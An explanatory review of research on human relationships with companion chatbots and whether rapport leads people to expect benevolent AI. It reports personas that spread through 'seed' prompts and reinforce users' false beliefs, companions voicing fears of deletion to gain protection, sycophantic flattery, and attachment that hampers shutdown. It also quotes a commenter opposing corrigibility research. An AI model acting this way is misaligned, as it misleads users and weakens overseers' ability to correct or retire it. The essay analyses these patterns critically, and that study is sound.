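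People also kept much control over chatbot partners they said they loved. A 50-year-old woman had been discussing unconditional love with her Replika and asked whether it ought to recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. A man who called himself "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it said that humans should be "prioritized at all times". Manoli and colleagues call this pattern "bounded personhood", meaning that people feel real intimacy with a chatbot but do not grant it the standing of a person.

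A 71-year-old retired social scientist was warier. He thought AI could offer to be a person's other half, which he considered dangerous because it removes negotiation from the relationship. "Everything about her echoes everything from you," he said. If he is right, AI companions will tend to seem kind to users who are kind themselves.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers, although nobody verified the writers' ages. They explain that a companion chatbot can seem to reciprocate because its replies respond to what the user has just said, its memory gives them a shared past, and its persona makes it seem like somebody. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not stop the writers from feeling guilty or obligated towards it.

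### A forum for people with AI partners

The best-studied community is r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about relationships with chatbots. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) analysed its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had about 27,000 members. Software grouped the posts by meaning, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the groups and classified each post. A second model's classifications agreed only moderately with Claude's, so the study's percentages are rough.

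By this count, 6.5% of these relationships began with someone looking for a companion, and 10.2% grew out of practical uses such as work. More people wrote about a partner on ChatGPT (36.7%) than on Replika (1.6%), though Replika users have their own forum.

The moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious, because it "tends to derail what the community is about". A member who thought that AI would be good to people because their chatbot partner was conscious and loved them could not easily argue it there. The sample favours posts that other members liked, so unpopular views about AI may also be missing.

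Even so, one member wrote of their partner, "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money". This is among the plainest forecasts in these studies. The member adds that the chatbot can't give them a disease either, which suggests that part of the reassurance comes from what a chatbot is unable to do, whatever its character. For example, it can't take anyone's money if it has no access to a bank account.

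Other members describe something like raising a child. One advises telling the chatbot when its replies become too sterile and praising it when they are right: "Do it enough, and it learns. Do it consistently, and it becomes yours." This is sound advice for shaping a persona, but it does not show that the model has learned to be good.

One member believes that in every conversation their partner "has to choose" between being Claude, a helpful assistant, and being Aiden, their husband. On this view, Aiden shows loyalty with each loving reply by choosing the member over his official role. But the assistant and the husband are two personas of one model, which may be following instructions.

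### "My AI" and the company behind it

The 13 people mentioned earlier who wrote memory documents for their companions appear to be the interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The study also used 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and a survey of members of several companion communities. The researchers kept only 43 of the 502 survey responses because so many were spam or poor in quality. The communities asked not to be called "users", and some objected to questions that seemed to imply that AI is conscious, so the researchers left those questions out of the version for two forums.

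The fieldwork ran from October to December 2025. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and participants had begun to run into more guardrails, the rules and filters that restrict what a chatbot will say. Participants described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized", and one complained that the company was refusing to let him speak. Some thought the guardrails existed to protect companies from liability rather than to keep anyone safe. About a third of the forum's discussions were about model changes or ways around them. The mood of its posts had been slowly improving but began to decline after GPT-5 came out.

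When a chatbot partner has been warm for months and its replies turn cold overnight, through nothing the user did, people understandably conclude that the warmth comes from the partner and the coldness from the company. They therefore see a new safety measure as an injury to someone who can't object. They are right that the company caused the change. But OpenAI also trained the model that had been so warm, and it later described GPT-4o's manner as "overly flattering or agreeable". Crediting the partner for the warmth while blaming the company for the coldness is inconsistent, because the company is responsible for both.

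Some participants credited the company with an improvement. One said that after the switch to GPT-5 their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Some also did not believe that their companion loved them. One interviewee felt affection for their companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and had no problem with this.

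Several people saw signs of an instinct for self-preservation when their companion asked for memory documents or said it feared disappearing, and these moments often deepened the bond. A language model can produce such statements because human writing is full of similar fears, or because the conversation is about deletion, so they are weak evidence of a wish to survive. The statements still gave people a reason to protect their companions.

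### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many people acted on that wish in August 2025. On August 7, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers after days of protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag between August 6 and 14. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small number of committed people wrote much of the sample.

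Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Most fitted none of the categories. Attached users often treated the model as an individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote, and a student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Users mostly blamed people rather than the AI. One asked others not to hate the new model: "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Another user addressed Altman by his first name and called the decision cruel. In a farewell to GPT-4o, a user mourned "my faith in humanity" along with the companion. This user had lost trust in the people who run AI but not in the AI itself.

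Lai also found that anger about choice and grief for a companion were separate. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. These posts were no more likely than the others to mention friendship, souls or betrayal. The sample is tiny, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers far more posts from the campaign, of which 5,566 (9.69% of the classifiable posts) were about user rights and AI governance. The campaign therefore included customers who wanted a say, people who had lost a work tool and people in mourning, and only some of them were defending a chatbot they saw as a loyal partner.

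In early 2026, after an earlier reprieve, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from its developer service in February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. If enough people love a model, its owner will find it harder to switch off, even for a good reason and even if the model has no desire to survive.

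### Relationship as a way to align AI

A few people go further and argue that a good relationship makes AI good. Wendell, a blogger who writes with an AI persona named Sage, published a post in Sage's voice in 2025. *AI Alignment Through Relationship* says "You don't tame minds—you raise them" and credits Sage's good character to Wendell's example, not to code: "I learned to care because I was cared for."

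*A Scribe's Reflection on AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, argues that AI steeped in patience, love and truthfulness will come to hold those values, just as good societies raise good citizens. In its words, alignment "is not installed like a patch; it emerges like wisdom". The post acknowledges that AI might betray the people who trust it, but argues that "life without trust is no life at all" and that people trust their friends despite the same risk.

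Others reach a similar view without speaking through a chatbot. *Matchmaking to Machine Alignment* draws on its author's decade as a matchmaker in India, where they watched even compatible couples separate because they did not know how to work together. It argues that for AI, too, "what sustains a system isn't control, it's trust", and that trust "lives in memory, repair, and mutual adaptation". On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, a commenter on *Persona Parasitology* opposes research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The commenter fears that OpenAI would use any success to make its AI "more slavelike". They have been talking to GPT-5.2 about designing personas that avoid one-sided relationships "by insisting on reciprocity".

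These writers make a better case together than any one of them does alone. Rules only cover situations somebody thought of. An obedient AI behaves only as well as the people giving it orders, and there is reason to doubt that companies will always give good ones. Humans who behave well when nobody is watching usually do so because they care about others, and they learned to care in relationships where people trusted them and made up after quarrels. If AI can learn in a similar way, it should keep behaving well when no rule applies or its owner changes.

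Much of this is reasonable advice to developers, but it is a much weaker reason for one user to feel safe. Wendell raised a persona, and other people who use the same model don't get it. Sage's testimony adds little, since a model will readily write in support of a theory that its user has been putting to it. *Relational Alignment* is more careful. It proposes treating alignment "as a relationship, not just an objective", but leaves open what would make a system trustworthy and whether this can work "without pretending the system is human".

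*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes all the way from its author's personal history with chatbots to the future of AI. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The author downloaded Replika in September 2020 and later put the essay together with Claude's help. They say that the arguments should stand on their merits, but also that "the path is part of the evidence". A few lines later they present the same history "not as evidence for the argument" but as disclosure. Their wavering is understandable, since five years of companionship can feel like evidence even to someone who suspects that it isn't.

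### Lopez's "Spiral Personas" and the replies

Adele Lopez's LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) gives a much darker picture of close relationships with chatbots. Lopez read posts from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a pattern that was very rare before January 2025 and became much more common that April, mostly among people using GPT-4o. Someone reports that their chatbot has "awakened". They introduce the persona online as half of a "dyad", and their old interests disappear from their posts. Then they start a project on its behalf, such as a forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. By the summer, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text, much of it about a mystical "Spiral" that stands for unity and self-awareness.

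The personas spread through "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT after the move to GPT-5, and about half worked. People also make "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so that it can return on another model. Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic because the personas reinforce their users' false beliefs, which doesn't require any intention to harm. Lopez considers whether the personas are friends, parasites or enemies, and thinks it most likely that they are not malicious and the harm is unplanned.

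The account is based on Lopez's own reading of public posts. Lopez interviewed nobody for it and gives no count of cases. The strongest risk factors on Lopez's list are heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but without comparable figures for other Reddit users, readers cannot tell whether these are unusually common among the people Lopez describes. The account is valuable mainly because it describes a sequence of events that other researchers can look for.

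Describing these posts as an infection tells us little about what the people involved believe, as one commenter objected. The commenter compared it to describing Christianity as a text that copies itself through human hosts, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. In the commenter's view, someone who believes that a persona is a conscious being in trouble will naturally spread its message out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that most of these people seem to take the Spiral at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about it, along the lines of "Everything is gonna be okay, a new era is dawning". Lopez thinks they also feel special for being there early, because the chatbot has inflated their sense of importance.

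This hope is close to a belief that AI will be benevolent, but the wording is Lopez's paraphrase, not a user's own. Lopez also felt a pull to reciprocate. After finding that two personas had included non-violence and the preservation of life in an encoded exchange, Lopez began archiving persona files "to return the gesture of good will". The later post *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites predicts, which is a fair question because the account is mostly descriptive so far.

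*Dialectic or Spiral?* (2025), a response by someone in a deliberate partnership with an AI persona, agrees with much of what Lopez says. It lists six risks, including "identity creep", in which the persona's mythology takes over the person's sense of self. But it says such a partnership can still help with creative work and reflection if the person stays vigilant.

*Who Gets Hurt* criticises researchers more harshly, complaining that every study treats people with AI companions as one population. It argues that the important difference is "relational posture", meaning what a person rewards, questions and allows in the chatbot over time. On this view, someone who wants only compliments will end up with a different companion from someone who welcomes disagreement: "You get what you put in." The paper also objects to counting grief over a retired model as a danger of AI relationships, since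 a company retired the model in the name of safety. The claim about every study is exaggerated, because Lee and colleagues sorted their survey respondents by how willing they were to steer their companions. But the criticism applies to studies that pool everyone who posts, and people who write about a calm, sceptical relationship probably attract less attention than people who announce an awakening.

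*More Than a Mirror* is by someone who has been in a relationship with Claude for two years and says that commentators theorize about such relationships without talking to the people in them. The author reports that Claude has repeatedly expressed a preference for an exclusive relationship, which they had not asked for. It also argued with them on and off for most of a day about assisted dying, and ended four conversations when they became disrespectful. The arguments and ended conversations are better evidence of a stable character than kind words are, because Claude did the opposite of what the author wanted. But if the same behaviour recurs in new conversations and new versions of the model, Anthropic may well have trained it in. In that case the author has learned more about how Claude tends to behave with anyone who is rude to it than about a bond with them in particular.

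### Which of the five arguments people use

The argument from upbringing gets the fullest defence, mostly from bloggers and forum members who have thought about alignment or spent months shaping a persona. The argument from character is more common, but people usually leave it unstated. They rely on it whenever they attribute warm replies to their companion and cold ones to programming or to OpenAI.

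Many users feel a sense of reciprocity toward chatbots. They feel guilty, make backups and worry about consent, but they hardly ever say that AI will repay them. Users mention familiarity mainly as a source of comfort. A 23-year-old who had moved to a new city told Manoli and colleagues that ChatGPT knows how to talk to him, but he didn't conclude that it must be safe. Nobody in these studies and posts says they are kind to AI in order to appease it. A 33-year-old ChatGPT user said he behaves well "for my own sake", because mistreating a chatbot might lead him to mistreat people. Perhaps people are more likely to joke about robot uprisings in a quick poll than in a long interview. People in the companion communities are also far more afraid of losing their AI to a company than of the AI itself.

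People with AI partners often contradict themselves, as other people do. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, held three workshops with 22 academic and professional researchers who analyse interviews and similar material. The participants used a chatbot to summarize fictional interviews, then chose pictures to represent AI and discussed them. Their descriptions of what AI was to them often didn't match how they had just treated it, and they mostly didn't notice.

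Members of the companion communities make contradictory claims about what a companion is. The campaigner who wrote about Rui believed that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. People who moved their companions to other companies' models thought a companion could exist without the original model. The two groups may disagree, or people may have changed their minds once it became clear that the old model would not last.

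Many people who believe they raised their companion to be kind also report that a company changed it in a day. If an update can undo months of care, the companion's character depended at least as much on the company's choices as on the user's care. A companion's character can also change when its user moves it to another company's model. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* found Claude "nice" but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o, while Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, came across as a "frat-boy".

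## Experiments on how a friendly chatbot changes beliefs about AI

Researchers can test whether a friendly chatbot makes people think better of AI, or just appeals to people who already think well of it, by randomly assigning people to talk to a friendly chatbot or a cold one. Surveys and interviews can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A person has to take several steps to get from rapport with a chatbot to the belief that AI will stay benevolent. They come to see the chatbot as a friend, and perhaps as something with a mind. They conclude that it means well or will repay kindness, and then they assume the same of other AI systems, including ones that don't exist yet. There is good evidence that a friendly chatbot can cause the early steps. The evidence on whether it leads people to believe in its goodwill is mixed and mostly negative, and nobody seems to have tested whether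 people extend that belief to future AI.

### Adjusting a model's friendliness

The most thorough experiment comes from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that acts to build a bond with the user. Such a model might joke, claim to have feelings or experiences, gradually reveal more about itself and show a personal interest in the user.

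The researchers used a steering vector to vary this behaviour in small steps and leave the rest of the model alone. They chose it over a written instruction to be warm or formal because participants could undo an instruction by asking for something else. In a test with simulated users who made such requests halfway through a chat, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

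A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each change them a little. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer, without changing the billions of trained numbers inside the model. If the activations are A and the vector is v, the model continues with A + λv instead of A, where λ is a number the researchers choose. At λ = 1 they add the vector once, at λ = −1 they subtract it, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

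To find the vector v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Software then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The researchers tried this at many layers of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. They chose layer 31 of the larger version, where the vector changed the model's friendliness a lot without making its replies much less coherent. Simulated requests for a different manner now moved the model by less than a quarter of a point.

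The vector also changed the model's sycophancy. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its friendlier models probably still agreed with people more. Some of the apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from agreement.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold model

In the spring of 2025, researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional subjects and the other half to debate UK policy. They also gave half of all participants a model that had summaries of their earlier chats. About nine in ten people finished the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a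 final survey about a month later.

The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling connected to the model and understood by it | +10.3 |
| The model is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
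| The model is likeable | +5.4 |
| AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

The shift from "tool" towards "friend" was one of the largest effects in the trial. It appeared within the first week and held steady, although people on average still placed their model nearer to "tool". Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, this is strong evidence that a model's manner can make people see it as more of a friend. People did not find the friendlier models more useful, so gratitude for better help can't explain the change.

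These figures measure the difference between the effects of a warm model and a deliberately distant one. Part of that difference may come from the distant model putting people off, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer would probably have an effect smaller than 14.5 points.

Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where the model could seem overbearing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the study's own model at λ = 0.28, which is fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects.

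The questions about consciousness matter more here than the ones about liking, because they were about AI assistants in general. One was about how conscious AI assistants seem. Five others were about whether they actually are conscious, feel emotions, know that they exist, feel hurt when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The researchers combined those five into the score that rose by 4.9 points. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious.

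The question about thanks comes closest to the argument from reciprocity. Someone who thinks AI is pleased by thanks would only need to add that a pleased AI will be kind in return. But the question about insults was part of the same score, and someone who believes AI can be hurt has a reason to worry about how it might react. Believing that AI has feelings could therefore lead people to appease it as easily as to trust it. The reported results don't include a measure of whether people expect AI to stay benevolent.

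Among people who had a single session, warm models raised the combined score by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalize from one AI to AI systems as a whole. They may be right, but people in the four-week trial took the survey at the end of their last session, while the others took it a month after their only one, by which time a small shift could have faded. The researchers also did not randomly decide who joined which trial.

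### Feeling known without being known

The trial is also a good test of the argument from familiarity, because some participants used a model with a record of their past conversations and others did not. People whose model had this memory gave an average score of 84 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier chats, compared with 33 for the others. But memory moved people only 3 points towards "friend", about a fifth of the effect of a warm manner, and it did not make the model more engaging or likeable.

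Warmth, however, made people feel remembered. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a relationship-avoiding one. Their feeling that the chatbot knew them came from how it talked, since it had no information from their earlier sessions. This is a problem for anyone who trusts a chatbot because it knows them, since they could feel equally well known by a model they had never used before.

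Participants' feeling of being understood and connected fell by about 1.7 points a week across all settings, and faster with the warmer models. The warm models' lead in ratings of how engaging they were shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the same period. When the researchers said they would shut down the servers and offered participants a chance to say goodbye, 44% took it, though it earned them no extra pay.

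When people grow more attached to a chatbot while feeling less understood, their attachment is unlikely to rest on growing evidence that the chatbot is good. The pattern was milder for most participants, and 45% came to both like and miss the model more. But 23% came to miss it more while liking it less, and this was more common with warm models. Warm models slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but using one for a month did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

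### Describing AI as a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a short message about AI could have a similar effect to a chatbot's warm manner. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none of them computing specialists, to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos were less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and ending. One explained how a language model produces text, another described its uses as a tool, and the third presented it as a possible companion with intentions of its own.

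All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the rest for cognitive capacities (5.0 against 4.5) and emotional ones (2.2 against 1.6). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. Still, with an average emotional rating of 2.2 out of 7, these viewers were closer to denying that AI has emotions than to believing it.

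Viewers of the companion video reported less trust in what language models produce than viewers of the tool video did (4.3 against 4.8), so seeing more of a mind in AI did not go along with trusting its answers more. Perhaps people expect a companion to have moods and therefore to be less reliable than a tool.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect on beliefs about AI's mental capacities. The participants also answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a made-up model called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and half self-contradictory. Participants accepted Theta's answers about three-quarters of the time, and which video they had watched made no clear difference overall. Those who had seen the machine video accepted fewer of the self-contradictory answers, 57% compared with 62% for participants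 as a whole.

Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated AI's cognitive capacities lower, but not its emotional capacities. That makes sense, because a bad answer about scuba diving is evidence that a model is unreliable, not that it lacks feelings. Users get far more chances to correct an inflated view of a chatbot's abilities than of its goodwill, since little in an ordinary chat tests its goodwill.

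Pat Pataranutaporn, who later led the analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and colleagues dealt with goodwill more directly in an older experiment. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that they asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot cared about its users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and the rest that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

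Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 79% of those told it was neutral and 44% of those told it was manipulative. People evidently accepted a good report of a chatbot more readily than a bad one, though they may also have doubted that researchers would give them a malicious therapist. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly, although everyone received the same advice.

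The participants' expectations also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer. Those who had heard that it was manipulative wrote more negatively and got more negative replies, and the difference grew as they talked. Language models tend to continue a conversation in the tone already set, so a chatbot can return a user's warmth without feeling gratitude, though a user who believes in reciprocity could take the warmer replies as proof of it.

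The experiment dates from 2023 and used GPT-3, which was already an old model, so it is better evidence about people than about current chatbots. It shows that a sentence or two about a chatbot's motives can lead people to believe in its good intentions. However, the participants judged one chatbot after half an hour, and the researchers had told them its motives in advance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would come to believe in a chatbot's good intentions by themselves after getting on well with it.

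### Humanlike design and trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, run in ten countries, that tested whether a more humanlike chatbot makes people more trusting. The 3,500 participants each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four or five minutes about everyday things such as food. Three of the four researchers work for Google, and the fourth worked there during the research.

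The first part, with 1,100 people across all ten countries, measured opinions of an ordinary version of the chatbot. About 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. But when asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, participants wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), its grasp of their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%), and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many people apparently rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought about it, so all survey items on what AI can feel call for caution. That includes those in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although random assignment means that the difference between warm and cold models is still real.

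The other 2,400 people, in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, took part in the experiment itself. Some got a chatbot with humanlike touches, such as a name, a human emoji, casual language and replies that took varying lengths of time. Some got one that was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. Others got one with both sets of traits or neither.

People who got both rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who got neither. The researchers write that this happened in all the countries they sampled, but in separate analyses of each country, the effect was statistically clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could have missed a modest effect in Egypt, India or Japan, but there isn't enough evidence to say that the effect occurred in every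 country.

The humanlike version did not seem more conscious, competent or intelligent than the plain one. This matches the single-session result from Kirk and colleagues and suggests that a few minutes with a friendly chatbot are not enough to change what people think AI is.

To measure trust, the researchers had participants play a game for real money. Each person received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot then decided how many points to give back. The person gained only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it had received. Sending points is therefore a bet that the AI will repay good treatment, so this experiment is the closest of the group to the argument from reciprocity.

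People who had talked to the most humanlike version of the chatbot sent almost exactly as many points as people who had talked to the plainest one. Further analysis ruled out any difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They also saw the chatbot as no more aligned with their own values. If seeming human were enough to make people expect kindness from AI, there should have been some sign of it in these results.

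However, participants had known the chatbot for only five minutes, and the researchers had told them that the AI was trying to maximize its own points, which is a good reason not to send it any. Someone who has spent a year with an AI companion might well send that companion more. The result counts against the idea that humanlike design automatically creates trust, but it doesn't show how a long relationship affects trust.

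Averages can also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people with a humanlike chatbot reported more trust in it and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, people whose chatbot had a name, an emoji and casual language but no added warmth reported less trust and were less likely to see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are more used to humanlike machines and so may be quicker to notice when one seems fake. This is possible, but the study compared three versions on six outcomes in six countries. Of those 108 comparisons, about five would look significant by chance alone. The researchers call these results exploratory, and it would be premature to draw conclusions about national differences from them.

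Warmth can even reduce trust in a chatbot. In an American sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people rated chatbots instructed to act like companions as slightly less likeable than others, and had less cognitive trust in them, which roughly means confidence in their ability and reliability. Chatbots that dismissed what a person had said also scored lower on both measures, as did chatbots that mentioned being AI. Frequent AI users rated every kind of chatbot higher. This may partly explain why heavy users in surveys are more trusting, whatever their own chatbot is like.

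Together, these experiments give little support to the common worry that a friendly chatbot makes people trust AI in general. But most of them were about trust in what a chatbot can do, and researchers have studied trust in its goodwill much less.

### Who returns the favour

Research on reciprocity between people and computers long predates modern chatbots. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 76 people search for information on a computer that gave half of them very useful results and the rest mediocre ones. The computer then displayed a request for help building a palette suited to human eyes. People could help by comparing colours on the screen, and could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the same computer as before and half on an identical one.

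People who had received good help made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for an identical computer that had not. They also worked more carefully for the first computer. Those who had received poor help made more mistakes when working for the computer that had given it, which the researchers interpreted as retaliation.

This study is often the first to come up in discussions of reciprocity with machines. It showed people repaying a computer but didn't measure whether they expected the computer to repay them, so it doesn't tell us whether people believe AI will stay kind.

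Effects found in the 1990s may also no longer hold. Reeves and Nass argued that the media equation arises because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. If so, a few decades of experience with computers should make no difference. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) tested this by repeating a well-known 1994 experiment on politeness. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) In the original experiment, a computer taught people some facts and praised its own teaching. People then rated it higher when they answered on that computer than when they answered on another one, as though to spare its feelings.

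The original study compared about 20 people and found scores of 5.6 and 4.5. Heyselaar's replication, with 132 people, found 5.7 on both computers. The obvious explanation is that people no longer feel any need to be tactful to a desktop computer. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite to both. The replication did not cover Fogg and Nass's experiment on favours, so that result has not been retested.

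Heyselaar thinks that people treat a machine socially while it is new to them, and predicts that this effect will wear off with chatbots too. Kirk and colleagues' trial partly fits this prediction, because the warm models became less engaging as people got used to them, but the sense of friendship did not fade over the four weeks. Unlike a desktop computer of 1994, a chatbot answers whatever a person says to it, so its social cues don't run out in the same way. It will take years to find out whether the prediction is right.

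More recent experiments suggest that people return favours to machines, but less readily than to other people. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found no difference in how people treated machines and humans when a human would receive the machine's earnings, though people may simply have been generous to that human. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants could give tokens to other players, some of whom were bots. Their odds of helping a bot were about a sixth of their odds of helping a person. The gap narrowed when someone who might later help them could see their choices, so participants helped bots partly to make a good impression on observers.

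Little research looks at what people expect from the machine. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) had 24 students at a Swedish university sit at a table while a robot waiter served another customer, played by a researcher. Both the robot and the customer could be polite or rude. The students generally disliked the rude robot, but many found its rudeness fairer when the customer had been rude first. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which preschool children more often acted as if they expected a response in kind from AIBO, a robot dog, than from a stuffed dog.

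So people seem to apply the rule of reciprocity to machines in both directions. But the students were judging what a robot would be entitled to do, not predicting what it will do. And the idea that a robot is entitled to answer rudeness with rudeness fits appeasement better than a belief in benevolence, as does the expectation in Talker's poll that people's treatment of AI will matter one day.

### From one chatbot to AI in general

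A person who rightly believes their own chatbot is benevolent still needs a further reason to expect the same of other AI systems. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, offer some evidence that people generalize without such a reason. They gave 392 people an impossible job, typing 150 random letters in 50 seconds, alongside four simple characters on the screen. For some participants, one of the characters finished the job. These participants ended up trusting the characters more and feeling more empathy for them, including similar-looking characters that had not helped.

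The researchers see this as a sign that one helpful AI can improve people's opinion of AI agents in general. But their participants did not distinguish much between the characters, even when each had its own colour. They may have trusted the idle ones because they had lost track of which had helped, rather than because they were reasoning from one AI to another. ChatGPT and a military drone are much easier to tell apart, so the result may not apply to them.

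The results on consciousness from Kirk and colleagues are better evidence that beliefs spread from one chatbot to AI in general, since their participants talked to one model for a month and then answered questions about AI assistants as a group. The belief that spread was about what AI is, and the participants had presumably used or heard of other assistants very like the one in the trial. Whether a belief in goodwill spreads in the same way is unknown. Most of the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said their chatbot had given them a more positive outlook on AI in general, but people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and no experiment has tested whether this happens.

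It is still only an assumption that a friendly chatbot changes people's beliefs about future AI. This would not be hard to test. At the end of a trial like Kirk and colleagues', researchers could ask participants whether AI far more capable than today's will treat people well, and compare the answers of the warm-model and cold-model groups.

Experiments might find that a month with a warm chatbot makes people more hopeful about AI, because the only AI they know well has been pleasant. It might also make people more worried, because some of them come to think that AI has feelings and so may want things that people don't want to give it. If both effects occurred in different people, the average belief would barely change.

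## Whether a good relationship with a chatbot is evidence that AI is safe

Rapport with a chatbot may make people more hopeful about AI, but whether that hope is justified depends on how the systems work. A good relationship could help cause an AI to behave well in the future, if the AI remembers kindness, repays it or learns from it. It could also be evidence that the AI will behave well, if treating someone well for a year shows what the AI is like.

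### What a chatbot keeps from a relationship

An AI can return a user's kindness only if some trace of that kindness reaches it. The most direct route is through the app's saved notes, which a new model can read after an upgrade. A note saying that the user is always considerate may make the model's replies warmer. But a rude stranger could paste the same note into their own settings and get the same warmth, because the text is the model's only evidence of how the user has behaved.

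The other route is training, where one person's chats have very little influence. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model in Kirk and colleagues' trial, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Five hundred chats of 1,000 tokens each would be one part in 30 million of that. Companies use far fewer examples in the later stages of training, so a chat they chose for those stages could have more influence. Even then, training changes how the model replies to everybody, without recording any obligation to the person who wrote the messages.

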